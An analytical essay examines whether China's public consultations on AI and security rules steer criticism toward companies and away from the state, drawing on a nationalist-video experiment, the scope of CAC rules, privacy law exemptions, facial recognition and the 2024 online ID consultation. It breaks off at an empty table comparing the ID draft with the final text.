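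A nationalist video might reduce criticism by persuading people that the clause is good. It might also change people's second-order beliefs, their beliefs about what others believe. A man who thinks the clause is dangerous may say nothing because he expects his colleagues to call him unpatriotic. If they privately agree with him and stay silent for the same reason, they all overestimate support for the clause.

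Fisman and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 10, how unpatriotic they thought it was to propose changes to the clause, and how unpatriotic others would think it. Participants rated it 5.1 on average and expected others to rate it about half a point higher. The two scales had slightly different labels, so this gap is only suggestive. People who expected more disapproval from others were less likely to write an opposing comment, even after the researchers accounted for participants' own views.

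To test this more directly, the researchers surveyed another 536 people later in September. Each watched a calm or an emotional nationalist video, then learned that earlier participants had given an average rating of 5.14, below the midpoint of the scale. In the main experiment, the emotional video had reduced opposing comments more than the calm one, but among people who had learned the average, the estimated difference was close to zero.

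Fisman and colleagues' abstract describes the effect as "completely erased", which is too strong. The follow-up was too small to rule out a large effect on opposing comments, and the change from the main experiment was statistically significant only for supportive comments. Everyone in the follow-up was given the average, and they took part later than the people they were compared with. A better test would have randomly withheld the average from half of them. Second-order beliefs plausibly explain at least part of the effect, but this has not been established.

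Fear of the government is an obvious alternative explanation. To test it, the researchers surveyed a further 312 people using a list experiment, in which participants say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Some lists included a statement that the government would punish people who voiced opposing opinions. Comparing the average counts suggested that about one in ten participants agreed with it. This estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the researchers could rule out a share above one in five. They conclude that fear was probably not a major concern. That is reasonable for an anonymous survey, but people who write from their own e-mail accounts may worry more. The researchers were concerned enough about retaliation that they had the survey company destroy its data.

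The videos no longer had a detectable effect on willingness to comment after six and twelve months, when the researchers resurveyed 333 people, about 15% of the original participants. With so few responses, the researchers could have missed a small lasting effect. Only about a tenth of respondents could clearly remember what the clause said. But a government that wants to quiet criticism of a draft mainly needs people to keep quiet during the 30-day comment period.

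No one has shown that the government made or ordered the videos. Many used strikingly similar language, which led to speculation about a common source, but nationalists copying whatever gets views would also produce similar videos. Of the 50 most relevant videos the researchers found on Douyin and its rival Kuaishou, 30 supported the law, and these had nearly 90% of the about 27 million views.

The bigger problem for the claim about AI consultations is that the experiment varied the videos, while everyone could comment in the consultation. It therefore shows how something outside a consultation can suppress criticism within it, but it can't show whether people would have been angrier without a consultation. In the control group, more than a tenth used the consultation as an outlet for criticism.

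The law was also not an AI rule, and much of the pressure on its critics came from the suggestion that only unpatriotic people would object to protecting the nation's feelings. A mother who wants a better warning on a chatbot is hard to portray as unpatriotic. A resident who objects to police facial recognition would be an easier target, since supporters could accuse her of siding with criminals or undermining the police. If isolating critics works in AI policy, it probably protects the state's own systems more than companies.

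### What became of the clause

The critics of Article 34 got much of what they wanted. In June 2024 Huang Haihua, a spokesman for the legislature's staff, conceded that the disputed phrases were hard to define and enforce, according to The East is Read's *Law professors attempt to push back expansion of police powers*. The second draft dropped them. Liang's *China drops controversial ‘hurt feelings’ clause from public security admin law* reports that the public had until 27 July to comment on the new version. The legislature passed the law on 27 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

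Article 35 of the revised law punishes people who spread material that glorifies wars or acts of aggression, if this disturbs public order. It also punishes wearing such clothes or symbols in public, but only if the wearer ignores requests to stop and causes a harmful social effect. The penalties are the same as in the first draft. Under that draft, an officer offended by a woman's kimono could plausibly have detained her for hurting the nation's feelings. Under the revised law, he would have to argue that the kimono glorifies a war of aggression, and she could avoid punishment by changing clothes when asked. "Glorify" is still vague, as Fisman and colleagues point out, but it covers far less than "feelings" did.

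It is less clear who deserves the credit for dropping the clause. China Daily's *Draft law on penalties amended* (2024) said legislators were addressing public concerns, while Caixin's *Draft Law Drops Clause That Bans ‘Hurting the Spirit and Feelings’* (2024) emphasised warnings from legal experts. An official in the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission later credited the legislature with tempering an aggressive draft from the police ministry, in an article that NPC Observer's *NPC Calendar* (2025) describes as informative but self-congratulatory. All three accounts could be true, since legislators who already disliked the clause could have used 100,000 comments to strengthen their case against the police ministry.

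Shen Kui, a law professor at Peking University, worried that the fight over one clause would draw attention away from the rest of the bill. He was partly right. Shen and five other administrative law scholars had objected that the bill made it easier for the police to take fingerprints, photographs and blood samples. They said officers had previously needed papers from county-level police, but under the bill the head of the department handling the case could approve the collection. The final law kept this lower requirement, though legislators added limits, such as requiring victims' consent and forbidding the police to use the data for unrelated purposes. The scholars had also wanted everyone facing detention to have a right to a hearing, but the law gave adults one only in complicated or high-profile cases, and only if the police thought it necessary.

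But some lesser-known provisions changed too. The first draft treated insulting a police officer as obstruction, and the final article on obstruction doesn't mention insults. So the row over Article 34 didn't simply distract people while everything else went through. It does suggest one way a consultation could help contain dissent. A government can give way on a well-known clause and keep more of what it wanted in clauses that few people other than legal scholars read. There is no evidence that anyone planned this.

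### A text, an address and a deadline

A consultation could also make collective dissent easier. People who want to act together have to agree on a demand, a place and a time, which is difficult when they can't organise openly. A government that publishes a draft for comment settles all three for them. It also gives them an excuse, since they are only doing what officials asked.

Jessica Teets argues in her chapter for the Wilson Center that governments like China's normally keep policy campaigners away from policymakers, but that a comment period lets campaigners approach them lawfully. She calls consultations "mobilization points for advocacy".

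The revision of China's women's rights law is a good example. Legislators opened it for comment on 24 December 2021, and within a month 85,221 people had sent 423,719 comments. China Policy's *avid public participation in Women's Rights Law revision* cites a Beijing newspaper that attributed much of this to social media, where influencers, lawyers and women's rights advocates urged people to take part. Commenters sent about five comments each, compared with just over one each on the public security law. Some of them may have been working from shared lists of points, though that is a guess. In both cases, strangers coordinated in public to put pressure on the national legislature through an official web page. Chinese officials ordinarily try hard to prevent such coordination.

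The website's running total of commenters probably helped convince critics of the public security law that many others agreed with them. It rose from 39,000 in the first days to about 100,000 by the end of the month. But the total included supporters of the law, and after a month of nationalist videos, a reader could reasonably have wondered which side most of the commenters were on.

Campaigns of this kind are also limited in ways that suit a government, since they end with the comment period, ask for changes to a text, and don't require anyone to meet. They can still be risky. The older China Law & Policy post *Public Comments on Draft Legislation* pointed out that legislators are more likely to notice a comment when many people make it together, but that organising such a group is risky in China in a way that it isn't in the United States. A professor at a leading university who publishes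 her comments and invites others to agree is probably safer than an unknown activist who gathers signatures.

Three rounds of consultation on the public security law, one by the State Council in 2017 and two by the legislature, did not prevent public anger over it. In November 2025, weeks before the law took effect, official social media accounts began to publicise an article requiring the police to seal the records of minor offences, including drug use. Many people saw this as a favour to rich and well-connected drug users. They also complained that the article's final version first appeared in a draft that had not been released for comment. NPC Observer's *What the Controversy Over Sealing Petty-Offense Records Says About Public Engagement* (2025) rejects the accusations of foul play but argues that the legislature's ways of consulting and informing the public may not be working. One target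 of the anger was Zhao Hong, a law professor and one of the six scholars who had criticised the bill's police powers the year before. A topic about her briefly trended on Weibo before censors removed it.

This episode can support either side. The authorities had consulted on the law three times and still faced an uproar, which counts against the idea that consultation brings lasting calm. But people were furious about a provision they had not had a say on, which is roughly what we would expect if having a say relieves discontent.

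The CAC's consultations give critics less to organise around. Comments on its draft rules for human-like AI went in by e-mail and letter, with no running total, so a parent who wrote in could not know whether seven people had commented or 70,000. That makes it easier to isolate critics from one another, whether or not the CAC intends it. It also makes commenting less likely to relieve frustration, because someone who gets no reply and sees no total has little reason to feel heard.

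## State and corporate AI under the rules opened to comment

The third premise of the claim about AI consultations, that the rules opened to comment bind firms more than the state, is mostly true. None of the five rules in the table exempts the police or ministries by name, but four apply only to those who provide a service to others, and most government AI isn't a service in that sense. The fifth, on facial recognition, covers police cameras as well as shop cameras.

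| Rule | Whom it binds | What it leaves out | Use by police or ministries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms (2022) | Providers of online information services that use such algorithms | Algorithms that serve other purposes | Covered if the agency runs such a service, for example a news app |
| Generative AI (2023) | Providers of generative AI services to the public in China | Development and use without a service to the public | Public chatbots covered, internal tools not |
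| Facial recognition (2025) | Anyone who decides why and how to process facial information | Research, development and algorithm training | Covered, with exceptions |
| Human-like AI (2026) | Providers of sustained emotional interaction to the public | Customer service, work assistants, education and research tools without such interaction | Covered only if the agency offers companionship to the public |
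| Digital humans (2026 draft) | Organisations and individuals that use digital humans to provide online information services to the public | Uses that don't reach the public | A virtual clerk on a public website covered, internal use not |

The last column is an inference from the rules' wording, and doesn't mean that the CAC has enforced any of them against a ministry. Han Kun Law Offices list news feeds, short videos, search results and shopping recommendations as typical subjects of the first rule. The last rule's scope comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures*.

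### Services to the public

Suppose a city government buys a large language model and uses it to answer residents' questions about housing benefit on the city's website, draft memos for officials, and pick out benefit claims that look fraudulent. Under the generative AI rule, answering residents' questions is a service to the public, so the city has the same duties as a company that runs a chatbot. The other two uses fall outside the rule. The fraud check could cost a family its rent money, but the family never uses the model, so the city isn't providing the family with a service.

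Companies benefit from the same wording, so a firm that sorts job applications with its own model is also outside the generative AI rule. The CAC made this clearer when it revised the draft in 2023. Article 2 of the final rule exempts industry associations, companies, schools and research institutes, public cultural institutions, professional bodies, "etc." that develop and use generative AI without offering a service to the public. Ministries and police forces aren't on the list, but this makes little difference because the list is open-ended and the rule covers only services offered to the public.

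The wording still helps the state more than companies, because the state can do more to people who are not its customers, such as detain them, tax them or refuse them a pension.

Shenzhen's government has published a list of its own AI projects, *政务领域人工智能应用场景清单*, in which a single project can combine a public service with internal government use. One project for labour disputes is meant to give about 500,000 parties and their representatives legal advice around the clock and to draft arbitration proposals for them. It would also help officials watch important cases, estimate risks and monitor hearings. The generative AI rule should cover the public service but not the officials' tools, even if both run on the same model. Another project would filter out treatment unrelated to the injury from injured workers' medical bills. A worker who has never used an AI service could lose a reimbursement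 because of this program.

The rule on human-like AI gives the police a different role, listing them among the authorities that supervise providers, according to City-Yuwa's translation. If a service poses a serious safety risk, they can summon the person in charge of the company and demand changes. They can also help to impose fines of up to 200,000 yuan when a user's life or health has been harmed. Companies may not share users' conversations with third parties without consent unless a law provides otherwise, so the police keep any legal power they have to demand chat records.

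### The rule that covers police cameras

In August 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China opened draft rules on facial recognition to comment. It issued the final version, the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), jointly with the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, and the rules took effect on 1 June 2025. They apply to all processing of facial information with this technology in China, apart from research, development and algorithm training, and are not limited to companies or to services for the public. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) gives the example of a surveillance camera that compares passers-by with the police database of fugitives, which the rules cover.

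This is the best evidence against the third premise. A resident who disliked the police camera outside her door was officially invited to say so, and the final rule gives her some protection. Facial recognition cameras in public places must be necessary for public security and marked with a clear sign. Operators must assess the system's effect on people's rights beforehand. Anyone who stores the faces of 100,000 people must register with the provincial internet regulator, and the rule doesn't exempt the police.

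But other rules can override several of the rule's protections. The operator must tell people why it is collecting their facial data and how long it will keep the data, unless a law or administrative regulation says otherwise. A similar exception applies to the requirement to store facial data on the device. People can usually insist on proving their identity another way, but not where "other national regulations" provide differently. That phrase looks broader than "laws or administrative regulations", and might include documents that a ministry can issue without going through the State Council.

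Consent gives the resident little protection. The rule's conditions for valid consent apply only when the processing is based on consent, and the police can normally rely on their statutory duties instead. Under the rule, she can complain to the departments that protect personal information. But the CAC's offices and the police inspect facial recognition systems together, so the police may help handle a complaint against them.

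Baker McKenzie also reports that the threshold for registration rose from 10,000 faces to 100,000 after the consultation. The draft had told operators to prefer other methods of identification where these worked equally well, but the final rule says only that facial recognition can't be the sole method in such cases. Shops, property managers and local governments all gain from these changes, so the changes don't show whom the CAC was listening to.

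### What the privacy law requires of the state

The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, is the main general law on the state's handling of personal data. Article 33 applies it to state organs, a term that includes ministries, police forces and courts. According to DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), a state organ must stay within its legal powers and procedures and process no more data than its statutory duties require. It must also tell people about the processing and store the data in mainland China, with a security assessment before any of it is sent abroad.

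State organs have more exceptions to the notice requirement than companies do. Both may withhold notice of their processing when a law or administrative regulation requires secrecy, but only a state organ may also withhold it because telling people would impede its duties. A detective following a suspect plainly needs such an exception. But the department that wants to withhold notice is also the first to judge whether giving it would impede its duties.

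Companies often need a person's consent to process their data, but Article 13 lets state organs do so without consent when necessary for their statutory duties. Article 26 allows cameras and identification equipment in public places if public security requires them, and the data can be used only for that purpose unless the person separately agrees to another use. Lee and Zhou, in *FRT Regulation in China*, object that "public security" has no apparent limit. Their main example is hotels, where several local governments have required face scans at check-in using systems linked to police databases. The Supreme People's Court had restricted facial recognition in hotels and shopping malls, but allowed laws and regulations to override this for security reasons. Guests who object to the scans will probably complain to the hotel, even though it may have had no choice.

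The penalties differ even more. A company that seriously violates the law can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual turnover, and may have to pay damages. Under Article 68, when a state organ violates the law, its superiors or the data protection authorities order it to correct the problem, and the officials responsible face discipline. The article does not provide for a fine on the organ itself. Lee and Zhou conclude that government agencies face only administrative liability, which depends on the state correcting itself.

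In 2022, officials in Henan province tampered with people's Covid "health codes", the app records that decided who could move around, to stop depositors from reaching banks caught up in a financial scandal. After a public outcry, the people held responsible received administrative and Party sanctions. Misuse of a state system can therefore have consequences, but these sanctions rested on the rules for disciplining officials and Party members and had little to do with the depositors' rights over their data.

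State organs may face slightly more legal pressure than Lee and Zhou suggest. Jia's *Authoritarian Privacy* describes a rise in "controlled" public interest lawsuits against them. A legislative office also declared local regulations unlawful because they let traffic police search motorists' phones. Such a check on traffic police can leave the national surveillance system alone, however, and Jia finds that Chinese privacy laws contain "unreviewable exceptional zones" that make state surveillance possible.

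Lee and Zhou use the cases of two law professors to contrast companies with the state. Guo Bing sued a Hangzhou safari park that had started requiring face scans from annual pass holders. In April 2021 an appeal court held the park liable for using his facial data without consent. Lao Dongyan objected in 2019 to a plan to use facial recognition in the Beijing metro, arguing that the transit authority had no power to adopt it without a public hearing. Weibo suspended her account. The authority waited nearly two years, then introduced the system at several stations as a voluntary express lane.

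This comparison is suggestive, but Guo had a contract and went to court, while Lao wrote essays about a plan. Both disputes also began before the privacy law existed. Lao may have achieved more than Lee and Zhou suggest, if her criticism helped make the lane voluntary. A better comparison would be between a lawsuit against a park and a lawsuit against a police force over the same kind of camera.

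### Matters that don't reach the comment page

In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the state planning commission issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, which cover the government's own use of AI. *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age*, by the state-run think tank CAICT, had already listed more than 50 models in use by provincial and local governments. The guidelines suggest 13 uses. Some are mundane, such as answering questions and drafting documents, but others are close to policing. AI could scan footage from drones and surveillance cameras for "anomalous behavior", or help law enforcement staff find leads, write case reports and decide how to handle a case.

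The guidelines do restrict departments. For common tasks, they should use only models registered with the internet regulator. Counties should generally use higher-level governments' models instead of building their own. Departments must treat AI as an assistant, display warnings about its limits, label what it produces and keep classified information out of unclassified models. If they provide a service with a large model, they must follow the generative AI rule.

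The guidelines give much less protection to a person whom the police investigate with such a system. They contain no duty to tell him that AI helped to pick him out, no right to challenge its recommendation and no penalty for a department that ignores the guidelines. Departments should collect feedback from users, but the user here is the police officer. The guidelines also call for "propaganda and education" to correctly guide the public's expectations of government AI.

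Digital Policy Alert's timelines suggest that the public had no chance to comment on the guidelines. Its record of them has a single entry, adoption on 10 October 2025, while its record of the human-like AI rule includes the public consultation. A tracker can miss a consultation, particularly one that officials held only with departments and experts. The CAC probably had no legal duty to consult, since it describes the guidelines as a "basic reference" for government departments, but it often consults when it doesn't have to. The public could comment on the rule for companion apps that talk to teenagers, but apparently not on the guidelines for models that might read suspects' files.

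Technical standards for government AI are even less visible. The Internet Society of China, an industry association, published *政务大模型通用技术与应用支撑能力要求* (2025), a standard for government large models, in July. On the cover, the association asks anyone who submits feedback to include relevant patents. So it had at least some channel for comments, but the request for patents is plainly aimed at engineers and companies. Ministries need not publish their internal standards at all.

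Much of what outsiders know about police procurement comes from the part of it that is public. Lee and Zhou cite a *New York Times* analysis of more than 100,000 government bidding documents. One facial recognition project in Fujian province could leave the police with more than 2.5 billion stored images at any one time. Police use such tenders to tell suppliers what they want to buy, not to consult the people in the images about whether they should buy it.

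The CAC consults only as a state body, so documents that it issues under its Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, don't normally reach the public as drafts. Some documents that the Party office helped draft have still been opened to comment, with a state body running the consultation. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), which the ministry put out for comment in August 2025, list the Party office among their authors. NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China* names the same office as a principal drafter of the privacy law, on which the legislature took public comments.

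The ethics draft is also a partial exception to the third premise. It requires universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies, many of which belong to the state, to review risky AI research. The reviewers would look at fairness, human control and possible misuse. But the duty falls on those who do AI research and development, so it does not clearly cover a police station that buys a finished product.

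### National security exemptions in Europe

Democracies also exempt national security from AI rules. Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation uses them. It also leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged. An exemption for the state therefore does not by itself show that a government is deflecting criticism onto companies.

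The European exemption, however, depends on what a system is for, while most of the Chinese rules depend on who receives a service. The EU Act expressly includes public authorities among the AI providers and users it regulates, so it covers a benefits office that uses AI to assess claimants, whereas the imaginary city's fraud check was outside China's generative AI rule. The Act also bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. Even then, they normally need advance permission from a court or an independent authority, which China's facial recognition rule does not require.

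The EU's exemption still leaves governments considerable discretion. The Act doesn't define national security, so a government may be tempted to interpret the term too broadly. Police systems are also listed in a part of the EU's AI register that the public can't see. European institutions, too, sometimes rely on guidelines, such as the Council of Europe's *Facial recognition*, which explains how states should respect privacy and data protection when using the technology.

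Courts, legislatures and the press can act where AI rules do not apply. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. A Cardiff resident who objected to being scanned had brought the case, and Britain had no AI act. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, and one of its tools was a risk-scoring system that took nationality into account. Journalists and members of parliament exposed the affair, a parliamentary inquiry condemned it and the government resigned in January 2021. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros.

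All of this came too late for the Dutch families, many of whom had lost their savings or their homes. But the critics could publish what they found, and the judges and members of parliament who took up the matter were independent of the tax authority. Lao, by contrast, lost her Weibo account over a metro system. So the objection refutes the argument that an exemption by itself reveals an authoritarian strategy, but it does not refute the third premise, which is only about what China's rules cover.

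### A regulator with limited powers

A more innocent explanation for the narrow scope is that the CAC may lack the power to regulate other ministries. As a state body it ranks alongside them, and it needs the police ministry's agreement to any rule on a matter they share. Officials who want to deal with deepfakes this year may sensibly leave police work out of the draft rather than negotiate over it for three years. They may also never have thought about the police, since they write rules in response to particular worries, such as parents' worries about companion apps.

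The facial recognition rule fits this explanation rather well, since it covers police cameras and the police ministry approved and signed it. The October 2025 guidelines fit too, because the two bodies behind them couldn't easily command every other department and gave them all advice. The police ministry also signed the rule on human-like AI, which covers only services to the public, but this is weak evidence either way. The police presumably have few plans to run AI companion services, so a wider scope would not have restricted them and would have done almost nothing for the public.

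The CAC's limited powers can't fully explain the lack of a strict rule on AI in policing, because China's leaders could order the CAC and the police ministry to write one jointly, and the legislature could pass one as a law. Jia argues that the leaders embraced privacy law partly to maintain the surveillance state, which would make that law's exceptions deliberate. That may be true of the leaders even if the officials who draft the CAC's rules are only staying within their powers.

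The claim about AI consultations depends on what the CAC asks people to comment on, not on either account of the motives behind the consultations. Of the rules in the table, only the one on facial recognition gave people a reason to write about police cameras.

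## How criticism of AI is steered toward firms

The fourth premise, that criticism is directed at firms, probably holds for parents who write in about chatbots, but not for many of the companies, lawyers and engineers who comment on the same drafts. It seems to follow from what the rules cover, but a comment on a rule for companies can also be a complaint about the regulator. The Chinese experts who attacked the generative AI draft in 2023 said publicly that the CAC was asking too much of firms.

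People also complain about AI on social media, in court and to their neighbours, where the CAC doesn't choose the subject. If they criticise firms there too, it is either because the firms deserve it or because someone has steered the criticism toward them.

### What would show steering

A state steers criticism when it uses law, media or censorship to direct complaints at companies or local officials instead of the central state. A large number of complaints about firms doesn't prove that this is happening. If Chinese users wrote 900 posts about face scanning in shops and 100 about face scanning by the police, for example, the reason may be that shops had given more people something to complain about.

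| What censors remove | Shop posts left | Police posts left | Share of surviving posts about shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of both | 810 | 90 | 90% |
| 10% of shop posts, 60% of police posts | 810 | 40 | 95% |

In the second row, censors remove complaints about the police six times as often as complaints about shops. Shops are the main target of the surviving posts in both rows, so someone who reads only those posts could easily miss the difference.

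A proper test of whether criticism is steered toward firms compares similar complaints about firms and about government bodies. The posts should be about equally angry, come from equally well-known people and appear at about the same time, since any of these could affect whether a post is deleted. The same test works for the courts and for the media, where one could compare how state television covers a leak from a police database and a leak from a company. Criticism can be steered toward firms without an order from Beijing, for example if Weibo moderators delete more complaints about the police because they fear the police more than they fear companies.

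### Privacy law as a shield for surveillance

Jia, a legal scholar, makes the fullest case that the state steers criticism toward firms. He asks why a government that watches its citizens so closely would pass laws to protect their privacy. His answer is that abuse of personal data has made people angry, and the central government has responded by presenting itself as their protector against criminals, companies and careless local governments. In his view, this wins it goodwill and may also soften criticism of its own surveillance.

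People in China have had good reason to worry about how private actors use their personal data. In 2016 a swindler used the personal details of Xu Yuyu, an 18-year-old from a poor family, to trick her out of her college savings, and she died of a heart attack when she found out. In 2019 Zao, an app that used AI to put users' faces into film scenes, caused an uproar because its terms gave it permanent rights to whatever they uploaded. In 2020 journalists found vendors selling people's facial data online for as little as half a yuan each.

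For the second step, Jia relies on speeches, state media, court cases and enforcement campaigns. In 2018 Robin Li, a co-founder of the search company Baidu, said Chinese people were more willing than others to trade privacy for convenience. The next day state television sided with his furious critics. Its commentary described a flashlight app that demanded ten permissions it didn't need, said users had no real choice about giving up their privacy, and called for better law.

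State television also runs a programme every year on World Consumer Rights Day. In 2021 it exposed twenty businesses, some for unlawful facial recognition in their shops and some for failing to prevent leaks from recruitment sites. Prosecutors in one Shenzhen district promptly set up a unit to investigate shops. When Guo Bing won his case against the safari park that had scanned his face, the *People's Daily* published a commentary saying that people could "bravely say 'no' to facial recognition".

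Chinese courts and prosecutors also publish "model cases", which advertise their achievements and show lower officials how to handle similar disputes. Jia looked at several sets on personal information. The people who claimed a breach of privacy won all ten cases in the sets from Guangdong and Zhejiang. In one, a court ruled against an estate agency that had collected face data without consent and suggested that the local market regulator investigate. The regulator fined the agency and made surprise inspections of similar businesses.

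Other cases rarely appear in these collections. A court in Shandong refused a customer's request that a pharmacy delete her data, because pandemic rules didn't allow deletion. Judges in Beijing rejected a claim against a residents' committee, ruling that it had handled the data in the public interest. In August 2023, Jia also searched the national database of judgments for cases that mentioned the privacy law. Only one of the 165 entries was administrative, the category for suits against government bodies. He warns that the database is unrepresentative, and prosecutors often settle matters with state bodies before they reach court, so the figure is only suggestive.

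Jia has good evidence that the central government portrays itself as a protector. But a privacy regulator in Paris would also say it defends citizens from intrusive companies, and nobody would expect its press releases to discuss French intelligence. In the Robin Li case, the public was already angry with him when state television commented, so the broadcaster may have followed the criticism rather than directed it. The commentary on the safari park said that state bodies, as well as firms, infringed people's privacy, though Jia writes in ChinaFile's *What's Behind China's Laws to Protect Privacy?* that the central Party-state itself is missing.

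His third step has much less support. Jia suggests that people are uncomfortable believing both that their leaders protect privacy and that their leaders put cameras everywhere, so the more they hear about privacy protection, the more likely they are to see the cameras as protection too. That could happen, but the same discomfort could make them think their leaders are hypocrites. Jia's evidence covers what the state tells people, and he offers no data on whether any of the laws, broadcasts or model cases changed what people thought of state surveillance. He says only that privacy law "may" have this effect.

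### One critic and three systems

Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua University law professor, opposed face scanning in both the Beijing subway and her housing compound. She made the two complaints within about five months of each other, so they are unusually easy to compare.

In March 2020, a woman in China found posters in the lifts of her compound asking every resident to download an app and submit face data for a new entry system, according to TechNode's *Face recognition is creeping Chinese netizens out* (2020). She raised the matter in the residents' group chat, as the South China Morning Post's *Facial recognition data leaks are rampant in China* describes, and then wrote to the neighbourhood committee that the plan broke privacy rules. The committee agreed to make face scanning optional. The Chinese magazine *Renwu* told her story that December. In July 2021, the Supreme People's Court told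 judges to support residents who asked for an alternative to face scanning for entering their buildings.

The subway plan came from a public authority: the director of Beijing's rail traffic control centre had announced cameras that would sort passengers into different security channels, with faster checks for people on a "white list" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2019). On 31 October 2019 Lao published a long essay against it on WeChat. She wrote that she worried more about public authorities misusing her data than about companies doing so, and asked the national legislature to review whether the plan was lawful (Boing Boing, *Chinese law professor's social media denunciation of facial recognition*, 2019). The essay was still drawing attention in December, when The China Project's *Backlash against facial recognition in Beijing* (2019) pointed readers to an English translation.

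In 2024 she objected to a third system, a national online identity run by the police ministry.

| Her objection | Who wanted the system | What happened to her criticism | What happened to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subway, 2019 | Beijing's transit authorities | The essay spread and reached readers abroad | A voluntary express lane at several stations, almost two years later |
| Housing compound, 2020 | Her compound | A national magazine celebrated it | Face scanning became optional within months |
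| Online identity, 2024 | The police ministry and the CAC | Her Weibo post disappeared within days | It went ahead, officially as a voluntary service |

All three systems ended up voluntary, at least on paper, which gives little support to the idea that officials respond only to criticism of private targets. The subway took longer to change than the compound, but this may be because it has millions of passengers, whereas one persistent professor can get a compound's committee to give in.

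A housing compound is not a purely private target either, since neighbourhood committees carry out much government work. Sixth Tone reported that the Shanghai authorities had pushed housing developments to adopt face scanning, and that one compound's system alerted the police when strangers lingered. Lao herself rejected a sharp line between firms and the state, arguing in her subway essay that the government also controls whatever personal data companies hold, in a passage translated by the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy. Fining a company would therefore do little to reassure someone who shares her view.

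Lee and Zhou mention the loss of Lao's Weibo account in connection with face scanning on the subway. Stella Chen (2022) reported in the *South China Morning Post* that all the posts vanished in September 2022 from the account, which had more than 400,000 followers. This was almost three years after Lao's essay and a month before a Party congress, and Chen wrote that the reason was unclear. Lao had also signed a letter supporting Xu Zhangrun, a colleague whom Tsinghua suspended for criticising the Party. If censors emptied the account because of who she was, its loss is weak evidence of how they treat criticism of face scanning.

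State media also published concerns about face scanning in the subway. In May 2021 the government's *China Daily* quoted a Beijing resident who was worried about scanners at subway entrances, housing compounds and hotel desks. He added that he accepted the collection of facial data for national and public security (Cao, 2021, *Focus tightens on facial recognition*). Criticism of where the state uses face scanning seems to have been acceptable in 2021 if the critic granted that the state had good reasons to use it.

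### The online identity consultation of 2024

On 26 July 2024 the police ministry and the CAC opened draft measures on a national online identity to public comment until 25 August. The measures aren't an AI rule, though people register with a face scan as well as an identity card. But any criticism of them was clearly directed at the central state.

China already requires people to give their real identities to many internet services, usually through a phone number. Under the new scheme, users prove their identity once to a police ministry app, which issues them a "web number" and a "web certificate". They can then give these to a shopping site instead of their name or phone number. The site receives less information about them, but the police ministry's system keeps the link between each number and the person.

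The official note on the draft presented the digital ID system as a way to stop platforms from using real-name registration as a pretext to collect more data than they should. It gave little attention to the fact that the state had ordered platforms to collect real identities in the first place. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told Bloomberg that privacy rules in China usually protect people from companies and other citizens, and only rarely from the government (*China's Proposed Digital ID System Stokes Fears of Overreach*, 2024).

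Critics of the online ID scheme criticised the government directly. On 30 July Lao wrote on Weibo that the real intention was to tighten control over what individuals say online. By 2 August Bloomberg reported that her post was gone. Zhao Hong, the Peking University law professor who had also criticised the public security bill, called the scheme a form of "licensing internet access". She argued that state agencies might protect data worse than private companies do, and that people have fewer ways to refuse the agencies. *Beijing's online ID initiative ignites debate* reports that the Chinese original of her essay disappeared, "likely due to censorship", while The East is Read was translating it.

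These two removals are well documented. A news agency checked one within days, and editors at another publication saw the other text vanish while they were working on it. Reports of wider censorship are less well supported. USAGM, which oversees the US broadcaster Voice of America, reported that many other negative comments survived only on foreign platforms such as X and Free Weibo. But Free Weibo also saves posts that users delete themselves, so a post's presence there doesn't prove that a censor removed it. ARTICLE 19 (2025), a group that campaigns for free expression, and Biometric Update's *China censors online criticism of digital ID plan* also report censorship, mainly citing Lao's case. Nobody has published a removal rate, and it isn't known who took down either professor's text.

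The removals happened while officials were inviting opinions on the draft. A column in the *South China Morning Post*, *China's censorship of voices critical of proposed cyberspace ID*, complained about this. Gueorguiev and Malesky's reply to the censorship studies implies that criticism is safer when officials ask for it, but any such protection evidently didn't cover everything that critics published elsewhere during the comment period. It was safer to send criticism to the police ministry than to publish it for other citizens, and the ministry received more than 17,000 comments, by the official count that China Media Project gives.

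This looks like censorship, but it is steering toward firms only if similar criticism of a firm would have stayed up. Shen Kui, another Peking University law professor, discussed the scheme's risks as well as its benefits, according to Biometric Update's *China releases draft case for national digital ID*. The website of the state-run *Global Times* ran an explanatory interview with the legal scholar Hu Ling. But Hu's tone was measured, unlike Lao's accusation, so his interview staying online doesn't show what censors thought of the target of the criticism.

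A better comparison is the Baidu affair of March 2025. The daughter of a Baidu executive posted the private details of people she was quarrelling with online, and users suspected that she had taken them from the company's databases. After a public outcry, *China Economic Weekly*, a magazine under the *People's Daily*, investigated how easily anyone could buy such information. So within eight months, anger about a police identity system led to deletions, and anger about a company's data led to an exposé in a state magazine. One would expect this difference if the state were steering criticism toward firms. But the Baidu affair concerned something that had already happened to real people, while Lao was accusing the government of lying about its motives, and censors might have objected to that accusation whatever system it concerned.

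The public security law further complicates the pattern. Scholars who campaigned against its clause on hurt feelings in 2023 were also criticising the state, and the legislature dropped the clause. Criticism of the state therefore doesn't automatically disappear, even when it concerns the police. The online identity may have been more sensitive because the service was already running. The ministry had launched it in June 2023, thirteen months before the draft opened for comment, and more than 80 apps began testing it within days of the draft's release.

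### What the critics got

The ministry approved the final text in February 2025, and it took effect on 15 July. The final measures contain several changes from the draft on points that the critics had raised.

| Subject | Draft, July 2024 | Final text, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
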